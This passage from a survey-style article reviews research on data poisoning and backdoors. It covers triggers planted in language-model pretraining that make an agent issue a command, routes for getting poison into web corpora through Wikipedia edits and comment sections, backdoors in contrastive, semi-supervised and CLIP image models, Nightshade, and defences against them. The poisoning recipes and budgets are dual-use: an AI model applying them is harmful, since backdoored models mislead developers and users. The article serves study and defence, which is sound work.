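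A behaviour that has to survive three stages of clean training also seems to need much more poison than the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues to produce gibberish, which was measured right after pretraining. With the rare string and declarations, in one run of the 4-billion-parameter model, the agent issued the command on 20.0% of prompts at the full 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' figure, it did so on only 1.4%. All the corpora were the same size, so the drop could reflect the number of poisoned documents or their share.

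It is unclear whether larger models resist poisoning better. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate with declarations and the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for their company preferences. At 0.1% poison, the 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points after supervised fine-tuning, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of its 19.0. The two groups used different behaviours, measures and training, so it is not safe to extend either trend to the much larger models that companies deploy.

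### Getting the text into the corpus

Outside the laboratory, an attacker first has to get developers to collect the text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, described how someone could edit Wikipedia just before one of its regular snapshots, so that the copy developers download includes the edits. Zhang and colleagues cite that paper's estimate that an attacker could change at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, the open model whose code Zhang and colleagues used, so they estimated that an attacker could change up to 0.27% of the whole dataset. That share depends heavily on the corpus. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a newer open corpus.

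Graf and colleagues looked at comment sections instead, which let strangers add text to many websites. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the final corpus by multiplying three probabilities. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 3.4% had comments. The program that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the comments the researchers inserted into copies of those pages. Of these, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3. The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

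This estimate could overstate what an attacker can do. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, which may block automated comments better than their page code suggests. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them without an account. Other developers may also crawl and filter differently. Advertising also lets outsiders place content on many sites, but it did not work because the advertisers' text never appeared in the extracted text.

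Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, did not affect the comments' survival because it compared whole pages, and each comment was on a different page. The other filters also worked on whole pages. They let through 7.2% of ordinary comments and 5.5% of poisoned ones, which is not a significant difference. Graf and colleagues also had a language model reword comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, but this did not significantly increase the share that survived. A comment's survival seems to depend more on the rest of the page than on the comment's own text.

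### Does a dirty label become an implausible text?

The wording matters more when developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues simulated this step on pages containing Zhang and colleagues' four kinds of poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, repeated prompts in 1.0%, and claims that one company or product is better than another in 65.3%. For the jailbreaking poison, the unsafe answer survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, so the rewriting usually broke the link between trigger and answer that makes a backdoor.

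Conspicuous and plausible poisons therefore fare differently, which resembles the old difference between dirty and clean labels, but plausibility and correctness are separate properties. Fendley and colleagues list clean labels separately from stealthiness, which is how well a poison escapes detection by a program or a reader. A filter for garbled text would let through the fluent but false claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. In Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, the poisoned continuation was a translation of the original text, so it could be accurate and still look odd to a reader.

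Making the text plausible also doesn't consistently weaken the attack, whereas using correct labels did for attacks on image classifiers. Hu and colleagues' declarations, which read like ordinary documents, worked far better than their conspicuous transcripts. But when Graf and colleagues removed the "User" and "Assistant" markers from their questions and answers, the effect of the plainer text did not survive fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it had shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points, almost as much as the marked text.

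A rule that training text must look plausible would still restrict the attacker, because text that demonstrates gibberish cannot be fluent prose. The rule would be less effective against harmful behaviour that looks ordinary. Hu and colleagues warn of coding agents that insert subtle vulnerabilities into the programs they edit, citing Schuster and colleagues (2021) and Aghakhani and colleagues (2024) from older work on models that write code.

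## What can an attacker do by adding unlabelled images?

An attacker who only adds unlabelled images to contrastive pretraining can plant a backdoor that appears in a classifier that a developer later trains on the embeddings, even if all the labels used to train that classifier are correct. The developer introduces class names only at that later stage. In text pretraining, by contrast, an attacker can write false labels into the data itself.

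### Tying a trigger to a category

Saha and colleagues tested what they believed was the first attack of this kind on ImageNet-100, a set of about 130,000 photographs in 100 classes. They chose one class, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a small coloured square onto half of its photographs, or about 650 pictures (0.5% of the data). They trained networks on the whole set without labels, then trained a classifier on each network's embeddings using labels for 1% of the pictures, none of which had the square.

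Their explanation is that the square looks much the same in both views of a picture, so a network can match the views partly by learning to detect the square. Because the square appears only with Rottweilers, the network learns to represent it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance. The developer then uses clean, correctly labelled pictures to train the classifier to label the region of the embedding space containing Rottweilers as "Rottweiler". If someone adds the square to a photograph of a goose, its embedding falls in the same region and the classifier outputs "Rottweiler".

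The test set contained 4,950 pictures from the other 99 classes. When Saha and colleagues added the square to all of them, classifiers built on clean networks mistook about 20 for the target class. After poisoning, the average across ten target classes was 461 pictures (9%) for MoCo v2, a contrastive method, and 1,442 (29%) for BYOL. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. BYOL's count ranged from 289 when the target class was vacuum cleaners to 3,682 when it was gas masks. Each class had its own trigger pattern, so it is unclear whether the class or the pattern caused the difference. With MoCo v2, poisoning 1% of the data raised the count to 1,683, while poisoning 0.05% had almost no effect.

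Saha and colleagues tested whether the attack works because cropping leaves the square in one view and removes it from the other, which would teach the network to match the square with the dog. When they put the square in only one view, the count for MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52, so the attack seems to need the square in both.

Without class names, the attacker also has only loose control over which wrong answer the classifier gives. Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler photograph in the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and found that the five most common answers to pictures with the trigger were Rottweiler and four other dog breeds. The poison had linked the trigger to a group of similar-looking animals, which the later labels divided into breeds.

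### A trigger that survives cropping

Random crops often cut off or distort a small square, which wastes some of the poison. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) replaced the square with a faint, regular colour pattern across the whole picture, which people cannot see and most crops preserve. Their attack, CTRL, poisons up to 1% of the data by adding the pattern to pictures of the target class. The attacker does not need to know the network or the training settings. They compared CTRL with Saha and colleagues' square at the same share of poisoned data, using three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam).

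| Dataset | Success with the square | Success with CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33–53% | 62–85% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4–6% | 42–84% |
| ImageNet-100, at reduced size | 6–10% | 20–39% |

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model. Let f(x) be the embedding of a picture x from the target class, and f(r) the embedding of the trigger r alone, each of length 1. Suppose that adding the trigger mixes the two, so that the poisoned picture has the embedding (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), where α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the trigger's strength. If x⁺ and r⁺ stand for the second view, the similarity between two views of the poisoned picture is

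(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α)[ f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) ]

Each of the four products is at most 1, and their weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum can reach 1 only if every product does, including the two that compare the picture with the trigger. Training pushes the sum towards 1. To match the views, the network therefore has to represent the trigger and the target class alike.

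When an attacker adds the trigger to a picture from another class, the picture's own content has, on average, almost no similarity to the target class, so nearly all the similarity comes from the trigger and the total is about α. Li and colleagues prove that it is at least α − ε/(2(1 − α)), where ε measures how far training falls short of matching views perfectly. This bound rises with α and then falls, because a very strong trigger overwhelms the picture that training must link it to. In their experiments, the attack's success rate likewise rose to 100% and then dropped to zero as they strengthened the trigger. In supervised training, where the label links the trigger to the class directly, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

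The developer's correct labels complete the attack. When Li and colleagues gave the classifier more labelled examples per class, both its accuracy and the attack's success rate increased.

### Is training without labels as vulnerable?

Li and colleagues conclude that self-supervised and supervised training are comparably vulnerable to backdoors, but their evidence supports this only in part. Their attack, CTRL, had a headline success rate of 99% on CIFAR-10, but this required a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned pictures. At equal strength, the rate was 36% in one test and 67% in another. They also attacked supervised training by adding the trigger to 1% of the pictures, drawn from all classes, and training those pictures towards the target label. This attack succeeded every time. An attacker with label control therefore still did better, and CTRL's success rates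 on ImageNet-100 were far below 100%.

A fairer comparison for CTRL is with supervised attacks that also lack label control. Turner and colleagues' plain trigger did poorly on CIFAR-10 even with 1,250 correctly labelled pictures, whereas CTRL used 500. The triggers differed, so the results don't establish which kind of training is more vulnerable. There is still reason to expect contrastive training to suit this attacker, because a supervised network can predict the label without using the trigger, while a contrastive network has to match two views of the same picture, and a pattern that appears in both helps it do so.

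Defences designed for supervised training did not transfer well. Activation clustering searches each class for a small group of examples that the network represents differently from the rest. It needs labels, and it failed to identify the target class even when Li and colleagues supplied them. Another defence, SCAn, looks for statistical oddities in the embeddings. With false alarms held at 0.5%, it detected 97% of triggered pictures in a supervised backdoor that used a patch, 63% in a supervised backdoor that used CTRL's faint pattern, and 28% in CTRL itself. The pattern accounts for about half of the lost detection, and the change of training method for the other half. In supervised training, triggered pictures get the target label but keep distinct embeddings, which a detector can find. Contrastive training mixes their embeddings with those of the target class, so they are harder to detect.

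A simpler measure, adding strong random noise to the training pictures, cut CTRL's success to 16% but lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Weaker noise did little, and a defender would not know in advance how much to add. Saha and colleagues had success distilling the poisoned network into a new one using only clean pictures. With a clean set a quarter the size of the original data, the number of pictures that the trigger sent to the target class fell from 1,683 to 38, but accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped from 50.1% to 44.6%.

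### Arranging a picture so that crops pair its parts

In both attacks, the two views come from one picture of the target class, so the attacker does not choose what the trainer pairs together. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) gives the attacker some of that choice through the layout of the picture. The attack aims to make a classifier mislabel one particular unaltered photograph, for example by classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Each poisoned picture shows that photograph beside one from the class the attacker wants the classifier to predict. Composite pictures like this are common on the web.

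When the trainer takes two random crops of the composite, one may contain mostly the stop sign and the other mostly the speed limit sign. The training code then pulls the two crops' embeddings together, as it does for any two crops of one image. The attacker cannot choose the crops, but the trainer draws new ones in each of several hundred passes over the data, so this pairing will probably occur many times.

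Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the pretraining images, which for CIFAR-10 meant adding 500. They ran ten trials per setting, each with a randomly chosen photograph and wrong class. With networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in eight trials for a classifier of everyday objects, nine for a face-mask detector and five for a classifier of satellite images. In a larger test that used the full ImageNet for pretraining, it succeeded against the face-mask detector in seven of ten trials. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate, but the attack did much better than Witches' Brew, an attack designed for supervised training. They adapted Witches' Brew to the same task and gave it access to a clean network, and it succeeded at most once in ten trials.

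They also built a backdoor this way. Each poisoned picture paired an image from another class, with a trigger on it, with a clean image from the target class. At the same 1% budget, the classifier put 96.54% of triggered test pictures in the target class. This is close to a dirty-label backdoor, because the trigger is on an image from the wrong class and the crops can match that image's content with the target class. But the result does not show how much the crops contributed, because the trigger and the target class also appear together in every poisoned picture, as they do in Saha and colleagues' attack.

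The trainer could regain control of the pairing by not cropping pictures at random. When Liu and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10, the attack on single photographs succeeded in only one trial out of ten. But the object classifier's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 39.1%, because contrastive training depends heavily on cropping to learn useful embeddings.

### Knowing the label without setting it

An attacker who cannot set labels may still benefit from knowing them. Saha and colleagues showed this by adding their trigger to random images from all the classes of ImageNet-100. They poisoned 5% of the data, ten times the share in their main experiment, but accuracy on triggered images was only five points lower than with a clean network. The trigger was not tied to any one class, so the network could not learn to associate it with one.

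This label knowledge is often easy to get, since anyone can find photographs of Rottweilers. It is harder to get for specialised data such as CEM500K, a set of 500,000 electron-microscope images of cells. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) consider someone who redistributes a copy of such a dataset and can alter some of its images, but cannot tell what they show. They distinguish this no-label backdoor from dirty-label attacks, where the attacker knows and edits both images and labels, and clean-label attacks, where the attacker knows the labels but edits only the images.

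Their attacker recovers the categories from the pictures themselves. A network trained without labels already gives similar embeddings to pictures of similar things, so the attacker runs the dataset through one and looks for a compact group. One way is to sort the embeddings into clusters with a standard algorithm and poison pictures from a single cluster. The outcome depends on the algorithm's random starting point, and in bad runs only about 20% of the chosen pictures came from the same class. The other way, contrastive selection, has no random step. If the attacker can poison M pictures, each picture x gets the score

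score(x) = Σ f(x)·f(x⁺) − Σ f(x)·f(x′)

where x⁺ runs over the M pictures most similar to x, and x′ over the next M. Suppose M is 3. If the three nearest pictures each have a similarity of 0.9 to x and the next three have 0.2, the score is 2.1. If all six have 0.9, the score is zero, because x sits in a crowd with no clear edge. The attacker poisons the M pictures closest to the highest scorer.

Wang and colleagues poisoned 6% of CIFAR-10 and 0.6% of ImageNet-100, and compared both methods of selecting pictures against random selection. The table gives the share of triggered test pictures that the classifier put in the most affected class.

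| Training method | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: clustering | CIFAR-10: contrastive | ImageNet-100: random | ImageNet-100: clustering | ImageNet-100: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 15% | 99% | 88% | 1% | 40% | 74% |
| MoCo v2 | 9% | 44% | 62% | 1% | 12% | 50% |
| BYOL | 6% | 48% | 41% | 7% | 24% | 72% |
| Barlow Twins | 12% | 20% | 44% | 1% | 20% | 74% |

Choosing pictures at random worked about as badly as guessing. On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the pictures that contrastive selection chose came from one class, so an attacker who knew the true labels would have gained very little. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with SimCLR by poisoning only pictures from that class, which raised success from 74.5% to just 75.0%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised success from 88.2% to 95.3%, so knowing the labels still helped there.

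An attacker without labels cannot choose the target class. The selection method picks the most compact group, and the trigger then leads to that group's class. The attacker can therefore cause errors but cannot decide in advance that a stop sign should be classified as a speed limit sign. The attack is also not hard to stop once a defender looks for it. PatchSearch, a defence made for self-supervised training, cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-100 to about 2%, whether or not the attacker knew the labels.

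Wang and colleagues also tested two newer image encoders, DINO and MoCo-v3, and contrastive selection reached 55% and 70% success on ImageNet-100. Both encoders date from 2021, so these results are weak evidence about the encoders that developers train now. The datasets were also small. Saha and colleagues point out that one earlier encoder, SEER, learned from a billion Instagram pictures, and they suggest that a few hundred poisoned pictures might be enough even in a much larger dataset. Their experiments cannot settle this, because the researchers doubled the number of poisoned pictures to about 1,300 when they moved from ImageNet-100 to the full ImageNet.

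### When the model labels the attacker's pictures

Semi-supervised training brings labels back, but the model assigns most of them. The developer provides a small set of labelled pictures, sometimes only ten per class, and a large unlabelled set. The model learns from the labelled pictures, guesses the classes of the others, and then trains on its own confident guesses, called pseudo-labels. For a batch of B unlabelled pictures, the loss on these guesses is

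L = (1/B) Σ 1[max q ≥ τ] · H(q̂, q)

In this formula, q is the model's list of class probabilities for a picture, q̂ is the most probable class, and H is the ordinary classification loss with q̂ as the label. The bracketed term is 1 if the highest probability reaches the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.95, a picture that the model rates 97% likely to be a horse becomes a training example with the label "horse", and one that it rates 80% likely adds nothing to the loss.

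In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) tested backdoors against five algorithms of this kind, with an attacker who could add only unlabelled images. Dirty-label attacks failed because such an attacker can put a trigger on pictures of frogs and trucks but cannot label them "horse". The model labels each picture by what it shows, so the same trigger appears with several labels and predicts none of them.

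An earlier attack, DeHiB, slightly alters each unlabelled picture to make the model guess the target class. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it succeeded 11–36% of the time when the attacker knew the developer's labelled pictures, and about 1% of the time otherwise. Semi-supervised algorithms crop, recolour and cover parts of the pictures during training, which destroys the finely tuned alterations DeHiB depends on.

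Putting the trigger on pictures of the target class works better, because the model then assigns the correct pseudo-label itself. Even so, small patches mostly failed, since the training procedure often cropped them out or covered them. *Narcissus*, a clean-label backdoor for supervised training, also failed, with success rates of 2% or less. The same trigger reached 99.5% in supervised training on CIFAR-10 with similarly heavy alterations to the pictures. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect this is because the poisoned pictures come with the target label in supervised training, whereas in semi-supervised training the trigger can stop the model from assigning that label.

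Their own trigger is a faint grid that repeats across the whole picture, so any remaining part of it still works. For most tests they poisoned 0.2% of the training data, which is 100 pictures for CIFAR-10. The success rate exceeded 80% in 14 of 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and was between 49% and 58% in the other four. During training, the model assigned the target label to more and more of the poisoned pictures, and the backdoor strengthened some time later. The model first learns to recognise the horses, and then learns to predict "horse" from the grid, which is easier.

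The attack succeeded most reliably when poisoned images made up between 0.2% and 0.4% of the data. With larger amounts, the model gave some of the poisoned images other labels, which weakened the link between the grid and the target class.

The attack also tended to do worse on classes that the model recognised poorly. With one algorithm on CIFAR-10, the success rate dropped for two classes on which the model's accuracy was only 72% and 65%, although the rate was also mediocre for two classes that the model recognised well. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in contrastive training. Their attack easily made a classifier label images as nearly any target class, but rarely as "dog", and that classifier recognised only about half of the real dogs.

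## Is a caption a label?

A caption resembles a class label. Datasets for CLIP store it separately from the picture, so someone can swap it without changing the pixels, and a reader can check whether it fits. Captions also represent classes when developers use CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labelled training pictures. The developer writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the picture's. An attacker who pairs a picture with a banana caption during training therefore influences the same comparison that the classifier makes later.

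In other ways a caption is not like a label. The person who publishes a picture on the web usually writes its caption too, and no annotator looks at the picture to choose the text. Captions are also free text. In CIFAR-10, a photograph of a frog has one correct label out of ten, but "my garden after the rain" may be a fair caption for it.

A caption can be separated from its picture, but the same person often controls both. Label control mattered for classifiers because false labels gave attackers something that true labels did not. Researchers have tested whether the same is true of captions.

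### How many false captions an attack needs

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on two sets of image-caption pairs from the web: Conceptual Captions, with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. Their attacker could add pairs to the training data but had no influence on how developers used the finished model.

In the targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to put a particular photograph in a class of the attacker's choice. The attacker adds copies of that photograph to the training data with different captions, all naming the class. The captions vary because CLIP can fit a false pair by moving the caption's embedding instead of the photograph's. When many captions accompany one photograph, moving the photograph's embedding is easier. Carlini and Terzis chose photographs at random and drew the target class from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With three poisoned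 pairs among 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a zero-shot classifier, and with 15 among 15 million it succeeded 20% of the time.

For the backdoor, the attacker put a patch covering less than 1% of the image on many different pictures and paired each with a caption naming the target class. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the smaller dataset, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. Neither attack significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

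The number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisoned pairs and varied the dataset's size from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. They judged strength here by how similar the model's embeddings of triggered pictures were to one another, because measuring success rates directly meant training 32 models for each setting.

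Carlini and Terzis compare these figures with supervised clean-label attacks, which needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. That is 100 times the share their backdoor needed and 10,000 times the share for the targeted attack. But the two sets of attacks differ in both the training method and the attacker's control over labels, since Carlini and Terzis's attacker writes false captions and the clean-label attackers could not set labels. Turner and colleagues' dirty-label backdoor is a closer match, and it needed about 75 pictures among 50,000. Counted in pictures, false captions do not look more powerful than false labels. The poisoned shares in the caption attacks are tiny mainly because the datasets are so large. This comparison is also rough, because the networks, triggers and numbers of classes differed.

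Some developers discard the captions after pretraining and use correct labels to train a classifier on the image embeddings. The targeted attack worked against these classifiers whenever it worked against zero-shot ones, but the backdoor sometimes worked only against the zero-shot classifier. Carlini and Terzis don't explain the difference, but the backdoor may depend partly on the caption's later use as a class name.

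### Triggers on real bananas

A direct test of the distinction needs one attack that changes captions and another that leaves them alone. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds on Conceptual Captions with 1,500 poisoned pairs, or 0.05% of the data. Three of their attacks added a trigger (a visible patch, a faint blended image or a slight warping) to random pictures and replaced the captions with ones about bananas. The fourth, a label-consistent attack, added a patch only to pictures whose captions already mentioned a banana and left those captions unchanged.

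They then tried to remove the backdoors with their method, CleanCLIP, which trains the poisoned model further on 100,000 trusted pairs. It combines the usual CLIP loss with a second loss that matches each picture and each caption with an altered version of itself, without comparing pictures with text. They also tried using this second loss during the initial training on the poisoned data. The table gives the share of triggered pictures that the model classified as bananas.

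| Trigger | Caption | No defence | Second loss during pretraining | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | replaced | 99.94% | 90.72% | 10.46% |
| Blended image | replaced | 99.45% | 99.16% | 9.80% |
| Warping | replaced | 99.17% | 88.42% | 0.10% |
| Patch | unchanged | 83.58% | 0.01% | 11.08% |

Without a defence, an attacker who cannot change captions succeeds about 16 percentage points less often than one using the other patch attack. This gap is much smaller than the one Turner and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where a plain trigger on correctly labelled pictures mostly failed. One possible reason, which Bansal and colleagues did not test, is that these CLIP models were weak classifiers, with about 19% accuracy on ImageNet. If a model often fails to recognise a banana, learning the patch would improve its predictions more.

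The fourth column shows a much larger difference. Adding the second loss during pretraining almost eliminated the label-consistent backdoor but barely affected the others. A likely explanation is that when the caption is false, only the trigger predicts "banana", so the model has to learn the trigger to fit the pair. When the caption is true, the fruit in the picture also predicts "banana", and a modest change in training can be enough to make the model rely on the fruit instead of the trigger.

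CleanCLIP itself worked about equally well against both patch attacks, as expected of a method that does not rely on detecting false captions. For the blended trigger, Bansal and colleagues measured how far adding the trigger moved a picture's embedding, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite). The average was 1.62 in the poisoned model and 0.57 after CleanCLIP, close to the 0.4 of a model trained on clean data. Further training with the CLIP loss alone did much less, and left the two patch backdoors with success rates of 99.8% and 70.12%.

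Huang and colleagues roughly estimate how much more poison an attacker needs when the captions are left unchanged. The lowest poisoning rates they found that gave a high success rate were 0.01% for a patch with false captions and 0.07% for the label-consistent attack, which puts the patch on correctly captioned pictures. These rates correspond to about 230 and 1,600 pairs, out of the 2.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions that they could still download. The search was coarse, and the result depended on the network. The label-consistent attack reached 95% success with a ResNet-50 as the picture encoder, but only 19% with a vision transformer and the same poison.

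### Replacing or filtering suspicious pairs

Several defences try to stop the model from learning suspicious pairs. RoCLIP, the caption-replacing method by Yang and colleagues, relies on the observation that, early in training, the model brings poisoned pictures close to their captions more slowly than clean ones. In every third pass over the data, the trainer replaces each caption with the most similar one from a changing pool about 2% of the size of the dataset. A picture of a deer that the attacker captioned as a truck then usually gets a caption about something other than trucks. On 1 million pairs, RoCLIP cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to 12.5%, and of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%.

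This reasoning assumes a false caption. If a picture of a banana with a patch on it has a true caption, the most similar caption in the pool is probably also about a banana, so the patch stays linked to bananas. Yet in a smaller test, with 100,000 pairs, RoCLIP cut a label-consistent backdoor from 97.3% to 0%. This may be because RoCLIP also crops, recolours and blurs the pictures and slightly rewords the captions, rather than because of the new captions. When Yang and colleagues used these alterations without the pool, they cut a patch backdoor with false captions from 42.3% to 0.33%. The alterations may well have the same effect when the captions are true, which would fit Bansal and colleagues' result with the second loss.

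Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, proposed a filter called SafeCLIP. Ordinary CLIP training can make poisoned pairs look as well matched as clean ones after a single pass over the data, so the filter has to act early. SafeCLIP works in three steps:

1. For five passes, the model learns from pictures and captions separately, which groups frogs with frogs and text about bananas with other text about bananas.
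2. The trainer applies the CLIP loss once, with a learning rate about a hundredth of the normal one, to link the two kinds of embedding loosely.
3. The trainer measures how similar each picture is to its caption and divides the pairs into a safe set and a risky set. Only the safe pairs train the model to match pictures with text. The risky ones continue to train it on pictures and captions separately.

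The safe set grows by one percentage point with each further pass. On 1 million pairs with a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the initial safe set held about 11% of the data and had a poisoning rate of 0.000375%. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 93.75% to zero.

A picture of a frog captioned as a banana scores low on similarity between picture and caption, but a banana captioned as a banana should not. Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on the second case by putting triggers on correctly captioned pictures. Its filter placed 94.5% of them in the risky set, and the attack failed completely against a classifier trained on the picture embeddings. But in their other test on the same dataset, about 89% of all pairs started in the risky set, so a filter that could not recognise the poison at all would be expected to place nearly as many there. Huang and colleagues measured how often a detector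 ranks a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. SafeCLIP's filter scored 83% for a patch with false captions and 47% for a patch with true ones. The attack in Yang and colleagues' test therefore probably failed more because of how SafeCLIP trains on the pictures than because of the filter.

A third defence makes a finer comparison. CLIP normally summarises a whole picture in one embedding and a whole caption in another, which can hide a small inconsistency. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, compare regions of the picture with individual words or word pieces. Their measure is the cheapest way to match all the regions to all the words:

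cost = min Σ Tᵤᵥ (1 − sᵤᵥ)

Here sᵤᵥ is the similarity between region u and word v, and Tᵤᵥ is how much of region u the method assigns to word v. For each region and each word, the amounts must add up to its weight. Suppose a picture has two equally weighted regions, a dog and some grass, and the caption's two words are "dog" and "grass". If the right matches have a similarity of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.1, the best assignment has a total mismatch of ½ × (1 − 0.9) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If the caption's words are "truck" and "road", with a similarity of 0.1 to both regions, every assignment has a total mismatch of 0.9. The method gives each picture the caption with the lowest total mismatch from a pool of 10,000. In practice it adds a term that makes the calculation faster.

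This method also depends on the caption being wrong. A patch covers few regions, so a picture of a banana would still match captions about bananas. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of label-consistent attacks from between 33% and 71% to 0% on three datasets. In the same tests, RoCLIP cut the rate to between 5% and 12%, and SafeCLIP cut it to 0%. These results are hard to interpret because the paper describes every backdoored picture as receiving a caption from the attacker's set. The main results for SafeCLIP, which also cut the rate to 0%, have the same problem. It is therefore unclear whether either comparison includes an attack that leaves captions unchanged.

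### Detecting poison without checking the caption

A detector can also ignore whether the caption fits. Huang and colleagues train a CLIP model on the suspect data and look at where it puts the pictures. Triggered pictures lie close to one another but far from everything else. Poison is rare, so in a random batch of 1,024 pairs a poisoned picture will usually have only clean neighbours, all of them distant. One of the measures they use is

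score(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q)/d(o)

where d is the distance from an item to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the sum covers the k nearest neighbours o of picture q. If d is 0.9 for a poisoned picture and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3. In an evenly filled region, it is about 1.

With the ResNet-50 encoder, this score ranked a poisoned pair above a clean one 99.9% of the time when the captions were false and 97.1% of the time when they were true. With the transformer, the figures were 96.4% and 71.5%, but the label-consistent attack mostly failed on that network, so the backdoor may have been weaker and harder to detect. The method takes about 15 minutes for a dataset of this size on four high-end graphics processors, not counting model training. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs that a refined version of this score rated most suspicious and trained again, most of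 the attacks they tested succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Detectors that worked on false captions often failed on true ones. A method called Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of a picture that produces the model's output, scored 97% on the patch when captions were false and 49% when they were true. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because replaced captions follow a template, which gives the model one strong keyword to learn, whereas unchanged captions vary. Another method, which uses each pair's training loss, found 65% of Bansal and colleagues' patches with false captions but only 3 of the 1,500 with true ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests, however, the same method did poorly with both kinds of caption, though somewhat better with true ones, so true captions cannot explain all of its failures.

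Mismatched captions are also common without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found pictures in Conceptual Captions that are only a notice that the image is no longer available, while the original caption remains. They also found a possible backdoor that no attacker had planted. Similar pictures of a birthday cake appear 798 times with the same caption, which correctly describes them. Using a search method that reconstructs triggers, they recovered a pattern that made their own model choose the cake caption for 92% of ImageNet pictures. A pattern recovered from a publicly released model did so for 99%. The search optimises the pattern for this effect, so the high rates alone do not prove that the repeated cakes caused it. But the case shows why checking whether captions match their pictures cannot find every harmful association.

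### When a machine writes the caption

Some developers replace most of the web's captions with generated ones. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh et al., 2023) describes training OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 on captions of which 95% came from a captioning model. The model generates a description of each picture, much as a CIFAR-10 annotator assigns each picture a class. Whoever writes the web page no longer directly controls the caption. If an attacker posts a picture of a frog with a patch and captions it "banana", the model's caption will probably still say "frog".

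Machine captions also stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and can change the pictures but not the stored captions. That attacker can create a false pair by putting a picture of a frog under an old caption about bananas. An image-only attacker on a classifier cannot do this, because the annotator assigns the label after seeing the altered picture. Running a captioner after the download has the same effect, because it generates the caption from the altered picture.

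Whoever makes the picture still has some control over the caption. A patched banana will get a caption about a banana, so the label-consistent attack remains possible, although a good captioner might also mention a visible patch. The attacker can also try to deceive the captioner. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) made small changes to pictures so that they looked harmless to people but led captioning models to describe something else. Their attack succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft whose internal workings they could not see. An attacker who controls only the pixels can therefore obtain a false caption. Wu and colleagues found that defences could work, but that attackers who knew about them could get around them.

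### When the picture is the target

Text-to-image models reverse the roles, with the caption as part of the input and the target taken from the picture. During training, the developer adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. An attacker who can change only the pixels therefore controls the target, while one who can change only the caption controls which prompts produce the pictured content.

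*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is an attack on text-to-image models, proposed partly as a way for artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission. A simple version of the attack pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats, which a reviewer would notice. Nightshade instead starts with a correctly captioned picture of a dog and alters the picture slightly. A person still sees a dog, but the model's encoder, which compresses pictures before training, represents it much like a cat. The model then learns to draw cats when asked for dogs. In a test that continued training an existing Stable Diffusion XL model, fewer than 100 such pictures were enough to corrupt a chosen prompt. So few are enough partly because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one concept, which leaves the attacker little clean data to outweigh.

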